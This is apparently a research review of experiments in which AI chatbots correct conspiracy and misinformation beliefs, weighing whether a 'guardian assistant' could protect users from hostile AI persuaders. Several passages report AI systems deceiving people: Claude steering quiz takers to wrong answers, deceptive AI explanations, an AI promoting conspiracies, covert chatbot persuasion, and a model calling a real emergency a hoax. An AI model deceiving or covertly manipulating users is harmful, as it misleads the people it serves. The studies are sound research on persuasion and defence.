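This error would be serious for a guardian assistant, because a user who hears from a trusted assistant that a real emergency is a hoax might ignore an evacuation order. People are easier to deceive about new events, when they are anxious and few facts are settled, and a model's training is out of date on those same events. A hostile persuader could also send the user to any news site to see that the assistant was wrong, then ask why they should believe its other warnings. Newer models may make the error less often, but every model's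 training ends at some date. Supplying the facts and a search tool was not enough to prevent the error here. It might be safer to require an assistant to find a current source before it disputes that an event took place, and otherwise to say it does not know.

### Vaccines, COVID-19 and climate change

The best evidence that a conversation is sometimes unnecessary comes from a vaccine trial by a separate research group, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, but had not had it as far as the parents knew. The trial measured intention rather than belief by asking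 parents how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. Their average rating at the start was 27 out of 100.

Some parents talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. Compared with parents who received no message, their intention to vaccinate rose by d = 0.48, or by 0.33 when the chatbot's messages were limited to three sentences. Intention rose at least as much (d = 0.53) among parents who read about 600 words of government health information. The chatbots' effect had disappeared by 45 days. Of the 648 parents assigned to the chatbots, 72 opened the survey but left before the final rating, compared with 20 of the 649 others.

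This is nearly the reverse of the breaking-news result, where the written facts had almost no effect. Differences between the readers may explain this. A parent who hasn't looked into a vaccine can learn from an official leaflet, while someone who suspects an official cover-up has a reason to discount official facts. A guardian assistant might do best to start with a good source and save the long argument for users who reject it.

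*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* returned to the standard procedure, with 554 participants who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to controls when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when the chatbot was presented as human and its messages were rewritten to match. The trial's examples of conspiracy theories included the claim that the virus came from a laboratory, so the AI may sometimes have argued one side of an open question, as in Dollman's conversation with DebunkBot.

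Correcting false beliefs is also hard to separate from ordinary persuasion in conversations about climate change. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* first asked people for their main reservation about the subject, and 1,947 had one. The most common was the belief that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic cost of climate policies. An AI can correct the first with evidence, but feeling overwhelmed is not a factual error, and the cost of a policy is partly a matter of judgment.

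### A chatbot that only asks questions

An assistant could avoid stating falsehoods by only asking questions. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot, called Chip, on GPT-4. Street epistemology is a style of conversation that explores how someone came to a belief and how reliable that route was, without arguing against the belief. Chip asked people why the belief mattered to them, where it came from, what doubts they had, and how they would view evidence against it.

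The experiment included 2,036 US adults in April 2024. Most of them rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and the researchers for each person picked one rated at least 6, preferring ratings near 8. Some participants then talked with Chip for about five minutes. Others wrote down their reservations about the theory, or their reasons for believing it. A separate group wrote down reservations about an ordinary statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

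Agreement fell in all four groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Chip did no better than a blank text box, and belief in conspiracy theories fell about as much as belief in claims about food. The chatbot had no reliable effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies, or on those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate.

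Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens beliefs of many kinds, and they warn that a malicious chatbot could use it against true ones. However, the experiment had no control group that skipped the reflection tasks, so some of the fall in belief could be regression to the mean. Neither explanation supports using the method in a guardian assistant. If reflection weakens true and false beliefs alike, asking users to list their doubts could help a hostile persuader who is attacking a true belief.

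One of the published conversations also shows a limit of only asking questions. A participant who thought that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered told Chip that undeniable proof would change their mind. Chip had instructions not to state facts, so it moved on to the next question.

### Who and what remains untested

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored five of the six experiments in the table (the antisemitism trial, both election experiments and both breaking-news experiments). The sixth, on COVID-19, used an adapted version of their instructions. The group has been open about weak results, but a mistake in shared methods can affect several experiments, as the 2026 correction to its best-known paper showed. The clearly separate teams found less effect, but their trials differed too much to count as failed replications. Meyer and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave no evidence,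 while Sehgal and colleagues compared theirs with good written material and measured intentions.

Most of the participants were American adults who took surveys online. The vaccine trial included Canadian and British parents, though nearly two-thirds of the parents lived in the United States. Sehgal and colleagues also mention two trials in China in which chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were rule-based or hybrid systems built into health services, so the trials provide little evidence about conversations with a language model. None of the trials in the table focused on teenagers, people with delusions or committed members of a conspiracy movement.

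The largest gap in these trials is that they tested only beliefs about public questions, for which a model could draw on published evidence or at least a page of news reports. Many of the beliefs a hostile persuader would want to plant are private, for example that an online partner is real, that an investment is safe or that a relative is stealing. An assistant would have no published record to cite against these beliefs, and it might have to rely on the user's own account, which the persuader has already shaped.

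## Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time

An assistant with no published record to cite could correct a false belief only if something else in a debunking dialogue also changes minds. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time and checking whether belief still fell.

### Four accounts of the effect

The simplest account is the idea behind the 2024 experiments, that the AI supplies good evidence against each person's own reasons.

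A competing explanation is that people defer to machines. They may assume that a computer is objective and has no political motives, a shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic. The 2024 experiments may have encouraged this assumption by telling participants that the AI was neutral. If deference explains the effect, mediocre arguments would have worked about as well.

The conversational format could also matter. The AI is patient and polite, and nobody else is watching, so people can admit a mistake without much embarrassment. Counselors and political canvassers have changed people's attitudes through long, respectful conversations. A less pleasant possibility is that the AI writes more than anyone can answer and wears people down.

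Finally, the fall in belief might partly reflect how the researchers measured it. Participants explained their reasons just before the first rating, which could have affected that rating. The statement they rated also often included their evidence for the theory. Someone who learned that a photograph was misdated might lower their rating of a statement that mentioned the photograph while still believing the theory.

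### Eight versions of one dialogue

The first experiment used GPT-4 and compared eight versions of the dialogue among 1,290 believers. The second used GPT-5.2 and compared the standard dialogue with a single message and with an unrelated conversation among 903 believers. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference from the standard dialogue that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

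| Experiment | Version | Participants | Fall in belief | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 points | – |
| First | Announcing the AI's aim | 132 | 9.1 points | 5.8 points |
| First | Framing the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| First | Asking the AI for short replies | 137 | 13.8 points | 6.8 points |
| First | Asking the AI only to inform | 127 | 11.6 points | 6.2 points |
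| First | Leaving the participant's evidence out of the rated statement | 164 | 13.3 points | 6.0 points |
| First | Taking the first rating before participants detailed their evidence | 137 | 10.3 points | 5.9 points |
| First | Forbidding evidence and reasoning | 129 | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 points | – |
| Second | Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 points | 4.6 points |
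| Second | Unrelated conversation | 203 | 1.4 points | – |

In the first experiment, forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoning was the only change that made a detectable difference. Asking for short replies cut the AI's output from about 1,230 words per conversation to about 590, which should have weakened the effect if the AI had been persuading people just with the number of words. The two changes to the measurement did not shrink the effect either, so participants were not just conceding a point about one piece of evidence.

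Each of the six null results could easily have missed a loss of a third of the effect, though Costello and colleagues estimate that each version had at least a 97% chance of keeping at least half the standard effect. Taken together, the six versions lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the standard dialogue, with a confidence interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. The features they changed therefore contribute little on average, but any one of them could still account for a few points of the effect.

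The announcement and the debate framing were also mild. Both groups still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", and the model had its usual instructions, so it had no reason to argue more aggressively. These changes are better described as revealing the AI's purpose than as removing its apparent neutrality, which is the description Costello and colleagues use.

### Forbidding evidence

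In the version without evidence, GPT-4 had instructions to persuade people without using "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other appeals to reason. It still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

The model turned to stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It asked one participant, who thought the US government had organized the September 11 attacks, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, but that person's rating stayed at 60. Another, who thought the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, read about dedicated doctors and nurses and stayed at 100. A few people did change their ratings. One, who believed in a UFO cover-up, went from 85 to 10 after the AI remarked that stories grow as people retell them.

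Among participants who began above 50, only 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard dialogue. The average fall of 3.8 points probably overstates the effect of stories and sympathy, because belief fell slightly even in the second experiment's control group and the AI sometimes used reasoning despite the ban. For example, it made a common argument against conspiracy theories when it reminded one participant how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, then asked them to imagine a global group keeping huge ones for centuries.

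Length does not explain the weak result of the conversations without evidence. The AI wrote about 830 words in each on average, more than in the short version, which worked at least as well as the standard dialogue. But when Costello and colleagues had another model extract the factual claims, it found an average of only 0.7 specific, checkable claims per conversation without evidence, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

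However, the ban removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much the AI's first message relied on each of 16 persuasion strategies. Belief fell further when the message relied more on factual rebuttal or on sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no reliable association with the size of the fall. The randomized comparison supports the rapport finding, because the AI asked only to inform used far less rapport and was no less effective.

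Making more specific claims did not predict a larger fall in belief. Belief fell further when logical arguments made up a larger share of the AI's claims, and less when moral and political judgments did. These are only correlations, and the AI may have argued differently against different theories. The number of claims may matter more on other subjects. Costello and colleagues cite experiments on British political issues in which telling an AI to use many facts was the most effective instruction.

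Participants' own explanations also fit the idea that evidence changed their minds. About 35% of those who had evidence-based dialogues praised the AI's facts or logic, compared with 5% of those whose AI could not use evidence. One participant whose belief had not weakened wrote, "I wanted their sources." People do not always know why they changed their minds, so these comments are weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons.

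### A single message

In the second experiment, some participants read a single message that answered their reasons and could not reply to it. After subtracting the change in the control group, Costello and colleagues estimate that this message had 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The 2.8-point difference between the message and the dialogue was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. Being able to reply probably adds something, but most of the effect does not depend on it.

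In the breaking-news experiments, by contrast, a list of 15 facts lowered belief by only about a point. This may be because evidence works best when it addresses the person's own reasons, whether or not the person can reply. But those experiments also covered different subjects and used different models. A direct test would compare a tailored message with a generic one on the same theories, but Costello and colleagues did not run one.

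The dialogue may have a larger advantage over a single message when a belief matters a lot to people. Among participants who rated their theory well above average in importance, the dialogue lowered belief by about 11 points and the single message by about 7. Among those who rated it well below average, the dialogue lowered belief by about 16 points and the single message by about 15. The single message clearly worked less well for important beliefs than for unimportant ones, but the evidence that the dialogue works better than the message for important beliefs is weak.

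Even so, a guardian assistant could often start with one message. A message takes less of the user's time than a dialogue, and fewer people abandoned it in the experiment (0.8% compared with 5.1%). The experiment did not test what happens when a hostile persuader answers the message and the assistant has to respond.

### Who changed their minds most

Trust in AI was the best-supported predictor of a larger effect. When Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total), each additional point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. The estimated effect was 10.7 points for people one standard deviation below average in trust and 17.4 points for people one standard deviation above. In the newest experiment alone, the relationship was too weak to detect.

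The effect was also larger for people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. In data from the first 2024 experiment, it was about 12 points for people one standard deviation below average on this trait and 20 for those one standard deviation above. The researchers measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. However, treated participants and controls scored about the same on average, which counts against that explanation.

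Participants in the newest experiment also said whether they had heard arguments against their theory before. The number they had heard made no detectable difference, but people who considered those arguments weak changed their beliefs less. The effect was 9.4 points for people who rated the arguments one standard deviation weaker than average and 16.4 points for people who rated them one standard deviation stronger. Some who considered them weak may dismiss any counterargument, while others may hold beliefs that are closer to the truth and harder to argue against.

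The evidence for these last two predictors is thin. Costello and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each, which compares how well the data fit a relationship and no relationship. Both were close to 1, so the data barely favor either answer. Such patterns can also be misleading. In the newest experiment, the dialogue was almost twice as effective for women as for men, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the three other experiments showed no sign of it.

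### Experts, machines and partisans

Measuring trust cannot show whether it causes the larger effect, because trusting people may differ in other ways. A better test is to change what participants believe about the source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. All had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some they were talking to an AI and others an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human-like style.

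Neither change made a detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who discussed a conspiracy theory and by 5 among the 449 who discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The experiment had no control conversation, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, but that effect should be about the same for every version.

The test of the label was imperfect. The word "expert" only implied a human. In that group, 45% clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI. Dropout was also very high, at 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group. The result did not change when Boissin and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded.

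In the COVID-19 trial from *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, however, the effect was nearly twice as large when participants thought they were talking to a person. The messages in both groups had the same human-like style, so style does not explain the gap. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, and no similar exclusion applied to the AI group. The researchers suggest that people may be warier of AI when their health is involved, or that attitudes toward chatbots have worsened since the earlier experiment. Both experiments indicate that the effect does not depend on deference to a machine,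 and the AI label, if anything, reduced it.

Telling people that the AI is biased against their political side is a harder test. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources on the other political side. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

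Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Warned participants still engaged with the AI, and they wrote more and argued back more than those who were not warned.

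This result helps explain why the earlier tests found so little. A 28% loss in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues would have been about three points, roughly half the smallest difference its comparisons could reliably detect. Perceived neutrality may therefore add a few points to the effect without being necessary for it.

Almost three-quarters of the effect remained after an attack on the AI's motives, which is encouraging for guardian assistants, but the attack was a single message that participants read before the conversation. A hostile persuader could repeat the accusation, adapt it to the user and cite anything the assistant said as proof. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin says the team plans to test an AI presented as an adversary or as a source people distrust.

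### What a guardian assistant would need

A guardian assistant seems able to correct a false belief even if it tells the user that it thinks the claim is false and intends to argue against it. It also does not need a close relationship with the user, at least for a short correction. This is good for safety, because an assistant that depended on emotional attachment would be hard to distinguish from a manipulator. A long relationship might still help, for example by making a user more willing to listen to an unwelcome warning.

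An assistant does need relevant evidence, which is hard to get for private beliefs about a partner or an investment. An assistant that could offer only sympathy and stories would resemble the version that lowered belief by 3.8 points. Reasoning might make up for some of the missing evidence, as it may have done in the breaking-news experiments. For example, an assistant could help a user find a check that an honest partner or adviser would pass.

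People can respond only to what looks like evidence, which a liar can also provide. Participants had little chance to verify the AI's claims during a short conversation. Costello and colleagues sorted those claims by type but did not grade their accuracy, so their analysis shows that specific, relevant arguments persuade people, but not whether it matters that the arguments are true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false labels from an AI raised belief in false headlines, and that adding deceptive explanations raised it further.

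Some evidence suggests that an AI persuades better when the truth is on its side. A web-searching model judged about 70% of the focal beliefs in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues to be false or mostly false. The standard dialogue lowered those beliefs by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all beliefs, so it must have worked less well on the ones that were partly true, plausible or vague. This may be because an AI has better material to use against a false theory. But the comparison depends on another model's judgment of what is true, and the AI in the experiment was not instructed to lie.

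A user who had learned to judge evidence would be harder to fool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) points out that earlier work left it unclear how much people learn this skill from a chatbot rather than just relying on it. A user who relies on the chatbot has little protection when a second, hostile AI offers equally detailed evidence for the opposite conclusion. The hostile AI can invent a document or a statistic that fits the user's doubts exactly, while an honest assistant can use only the evidence it can find.

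## Follow-up surveys on how long corrections last

A hostile persuader may approach a user weeks after a guardian assistant has corrected a belief, when the user has forgotten most of the evidence. The protection that remains depends on how quickly the correction fades. Some of the teams that tested debunking dialogues surveyed participants again ten days to two months later, and most of these found that at least part of the effect remained. They measured this in two ways, which can produce quite different results.

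### Two measures of persistence

The more direct method compares the randomized groups again, using an equation such as:

later rating = a + b × treated + c × first rating

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the debunking dialogue and 0 for controls, so b is the effect that remains. Suppose both groups start at 80, and right after the conversations the treated group averages 64 and the control group 79. A month later the averages are 71 and 77. The effect was 15 points at first and is now 6, so 40% of it has persisted. Looking only at the treated group would overstate persistence. Its average is still 9 points below where it started, which is 56% of the initial 16-point drop, but the controls have also dropped 3 points without any correction.

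The other method comes from a study of voters by Lin and colleagues. It sets the groups aside and uses each person's two earlier ratings to predict the later one:

later rating = a + w × second rating + c × first rating

The weight w is the estimated share of the immediate change that persisted. Suppose two people start at 80, and after the conversation one is at 60 and the other is still at 80. If they are at 70 and 78 a month later, the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 8, so w is 0.4. The regression averages over many such comparisons. The weight would be 1 if nothing had faded, and should be 0 if everything had.

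Only the comparison between people randomly assigned to have the dialogue and those who were not is a clean causal test. The people who changed their minds a lot were not randomly selected. They may already have been doubting the theory and might have come to believe it less anyway.

Noise in the ratings can also make w positive when a conversation has no effect. If each rating is a person's steady conviction plus fresh noise, and any two ratings correlate at 0.8, the second rating is as good a clue to that conviction as the first. The best prediction of the third rating therefore gives each of them a weight of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. A researcher could misread this as 44% persistence of a change that never happened. The distortion is smaller when a conversation changes people's convictions a lot, and noise can also lower w when a real change has lasted.

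Researchers use w anyway because it is more precise. Many treated people do not change their minds, and including them in a comparison of whole groups dilutes any lasting effect on the others.

### Conspiracy theories after weeks and months

The longest follow-up of a belief that participants had discussed with an AI comes from the first of the 2024 experiments, which included surveys after ten days and two months. The second experiment had no follow-up. In the corrected data record, Costello and colleagues still report an effect after two months. The record's description does not give the number of people who returned or the size of the effect for either survey, so it does not show how much of the effect lasted.

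In the antisemitism trial, Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again after 35 to 44 days, and 896 of the 1,224 (73%) returned. Return rates did not differ reliably between the groups. Each person saw the same summary of their belief as before and rated it again.

Among treated participants, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 right after the dialogue and had since risen only to 70.3, so 80% of the fall remained. The estimate of w was much lower, at 0.49 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.53). Rabb and colleagues explain that the effect shrank mostly because belief fell in the control group, not because it rebounded in the treated group. This is regression to the mean again, and it was probably slow to appear because people who rate a statement twice within minutes are in the same mood both times and may remember their first answer.

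Belief was also lower in the treated group in the randomized comparison, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. This comparison is the better evidence that the dialogue had a lasting effect, while the 49% is a rough estimate of how much of the effect remained.

The two methods give different results for attitudes toward Jews. Among participants who started out unfavorable, w was 0.53, which suggests that about half of the improvement persisted. The randomized comparison found no reliable difference in this group. The group was small and the initial effect was modest, so some improvement may well have lasted, but the trial does not establish that it did.

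In the vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbots' effect on parents' intentions had disappeared by 45 days. An intention to vaccinate a child within a year may be easier to lose than a doubt about a conspiracy theory, since a parent begins to give up the intention just by putting off the appointment for a month.

### Later events in the news

The breaking-news experiments tested whether a correction about one event would make people less suspicious about the next. This is a harder test than asking about the same belief again. It is also closer to what a guardian assistant would have to achieve, because a hostile persuader can always switch to a different story.

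Two months after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Pennsylvania, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Costello and colleagues began a survey about this incident four days later. Of the 462 people who had held a conspiratorial belief about the first attempt and whose assignment to the treatment or control group was recorded, 270 (58%) took part. The two groups returned at almost the same rate.

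In the survey, participants said who they thought would end up knowing the truth about the second attempt. Treated participants had about half the odds of controls of answering that only a few powerful people would know it (odds ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84). For example, if half of the controls gave that answer, about a third of the treated participants would have. The result was similar for the belief that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48).

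People who come back for a second survey may differ from those who don't, so the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the dropouts. The odds ratios barely changed, at 0.55 and 0.49. Still, the experiment was small and not preregistered, and it measured whether people expected a cover-up rather than whether they believed a particular theory.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. Two and a half weeks after Charlie Kirk's death, an attacker shot people at a Mormon church in Michigan and set fire to it. The survey began 11 days after the attack, about three weeks after the conversations. Of 1,042 believers, 872 returned (84%). Belief in a conspiracy behind the church attack was 0.5 points lower in the treated group, with a confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Costello and colleagues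 note that participants were less suspicious about this event to begin with, which may have left less suspicion to reduce.

The same survey asked about general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small hidden groups control world politics. Treated participants scored 3.3 points lower than controls, which was barely significant (p = 0.044). But differences in who returned for the survey may have exaggerated the effect. On one question from the original experiment, about whether there was a cover-up, treated participants who returned had ended the first session less suspicious than those who did not, while controls who returned had ended it more suspicious. After weighting, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

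A stricter check removes extreme answers from the group in which more people returned for the follow-up, until the return rates match. With this check, the estimated effect on general conspiracy beliefs was between 1.1 and 5.7 points, and the confidence interval around that range included zero. Costello and colleagues point out that the 2024 experiments found a similar drop of about 2.5 points in belief in other theories. This makes a small real effect more plausible, but the Kirk data alone do not show one.

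The researchers also estimated w, this time using ratings of the Kirk theory to predict the new beliefs. About 12% of the immediate change carried over to beliefs about the church attack and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs. These figures are consistent with the weak randomized results. The dialogue had lowered belief by about 7.5 points, so they imply later effects of only 0.9 and 1.4 points, too small for the experiment to detect by comparing groups.

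The estimates may also overstate what carried over, because someone whose second rating of the Kirk theory was low may be less drawn to conspiracy theories than their first rating suggested. The estimated carry-over did not differ reliably between treated participants and controls. Costello and colleagues expected this, because a real change of mind should last whatever caused it, but noise would produce the same pattern. They call the evidence suggestive.

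There are two possible explanations for why the Trump follow-up did better, and two case studies cannot separate them. One is that the AI in that experiment had few facts and often urged people to be careful about unfinished investigations, which is advice that applies to any new event. The AI in the Kirk experiment relied more on facts about that shooting, which were useless for judging an attack on a church. The other is that the second attempt on Trump was much more like the first than the church attack was like Kirk's killing.

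### Fact-checks and political persuasion

Corrections from an AI do not seem to fade unusually fast. The best comparison with ordinary fact-checks comes from eight experiments that Coppock and colleagues ran with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. Their article originally reported that 66% of the effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lower these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is no longer distinguishable from zero. The old percentages were left over from an earlier draft, and the claim of a lasting effect came from code that analyzed the wrong survey.

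The corrected average also combines topics on which persistence varied widely. Six of the fact-checks had a follow-up survey more than two weeks later. One, about a remark attributed to Trump on the separation of migrant children from their parents, had lost almost none of its effect, while the other five no longer had a detectable effect. An average persistence of a third can therefore result from a few corrections that last and many that don't, and the same could be true of debunking dialogues.

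Political persuasion by AI fades at a similar rate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, roughly a third remained after a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The initial effects were small. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points toward Trump after talking with a chatbot that favored him, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris, so a third of either shift is about one point.

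| Subject | Source of the argument | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the 2020 election | Fact-check | One week | 49% |
| Claims about the 2020 election | Fact-check | More than two weeks | 34%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | AI dialogue | Five to six weeks | 49% |
| British political issues | AI dialogue | One month | 36% to 42% |
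| US presidential candidates | AI dialogue | One month | About a third |

The antisemitism trial has the highest figure for a delay of a month or more. But the studies differ in subject, participants and statistical method, so a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points is not good evidence that changes in factual belief last longer than changes in political opinion, or that the effect of a tailored conversation lasts longer than that of a fact-check. For someone deciding whether to build a guardian assistant, the number of points left matters more than the percentage, because half of a 13-point correction is more than the whole immediate effect in the election-fraud trials.

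### Whether planted falsehoods last as long

It is not yet established whether falsehoods from a hostile persuader outlast corrections. If they did, a guardian assistant would have less influence than the persuader over time, even if both AIs were equally persuasive at first. A fair test would have the same AI argue for a set of claims with one group and against them with another, then survey both groups after the same delay.

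The closest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI persuaded people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory that it was true. A subsequent correction could reverse the effect. A newly planted belief can therefore be corrected, at least when nobody defends it, but the study does not show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction.

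The political experiments suggest that opinions an AI has recently changed tend to drift back, and a planted falsehood might also fade. Whether it does could depend largely on what the person hears next. Someone who has come to believe a false claim about an election will probably meet people who dispute it, but someone who falsely believes that a relative is stealing from them may discuss it only with the persuader.

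### What happens between the surveys

None of these studies arranged for a hostile persuader to keep trying to change participants' minds before the follow-up, so the surveys measure how fast a correction fades when it goes mostly unchallenged. They also leave out the people who did not return, who were more than four in ten of the participants in the Trump study.

A large field experiment comes closer to testing continued pressure, although it did not involve correcting a false belief. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These chatbots had instructions to mention the subject only in passing,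 when it fit naturally into a conversation.

After eight weeks, the chatbot's covert persuasion had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction it argued. A single conversation openly about the subject shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up. The main obstacle was too few chances to raise the subject. It never came up with 40% of the targeted participants, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app to encourage it.

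In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more favorable picture of it and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. So the same platform could produce a fairly durable change when people actually discussed the subject.

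This is reassuring about an everyday assistant that has to hide its purpose, but less so about a fake romantic partner or a fraudulent financial adviser. These can bring up the subject every day without seeming odd, because the relationship is about that subject. They would therefore have repeated chances to have the long, focused conversations that work best.

In a direct test, researchers would correct a false belief, then randomly assign some participants to several weeks of contact with an AI that tries to restore it. Half of that group could have access to a guardian assistant during those weeks, and researchers would explain the experiment honestly at the end. The debunking trials gave each person one dialogue before the follow-up, whereas a guardian assistant could repeat a correction or answer a new argument on the day it appears. If false beliefs return mainly because people forget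 the evidence, a short reminder might be enough. To counter a persuader that adapts to each reply, the assistant would probably need new arguments as well.

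## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders, and stronger and weaker AI

If a guardian assistant and a hostile persuader can both keep producing new arguments, the outcome depends largely on which is more convincing. Researchers have mostly tested one persuader at a time, comparing AI with people or one model with another. In experiments with models from 2023 and earlier, AI was roughly as persuasive as ordinary people, but by the spring of 2026 it was more persuasive than champion debaters.

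### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for 600 short online debates. Each participant first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023). After debating for about ten minutes, participants rated the proposition again. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

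Compared with debates between two people who had no such data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the data (confidence interval 26% to 161%). The odds were 22% higher when GPT-4 did not have the data, but a study of this size could not distinguish that difference from zero. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who didn't.

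The article originally concluded that GPT-4 had used the personal data effectively. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later reported a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07 instead of 0.04). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but the data may not be the reason.

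The debate format also makes the result hard to generalize. Participants had to argue for an assigned side, and their opinions tended to move toward that side in every version except the one where GPT-4 had personal data. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not use its ability to write a lot in a few seconds.

### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

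A quiz makes it easier to separate truthful from deceptive persuasion, because each question has a right answer. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

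Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version). For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. Those who worked alone got 70% of the questions right, and the table shows how much each kind of persuader changed that figure.

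| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points more correct | 15.1 points fewer correct |
| Paid humans | 7.8 points more correct | 7.8 points fewer correct |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people. Quiz takers followed its wrong advice 10.3 percentage points more often than a human's, but its right advice only 3.5 points more often. One reason is that they already followed truthful humans 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better.

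On average, truthful Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, and deceptive Claude spoiled about 22% of the right ones. The table could also make Claude look better at deceiving people than at helping them, because people working alone got only 30% of the questions wrong. Truthful advice could therefore raise their score by at most 30 points, while deceptive advice could lower it by up to 70.

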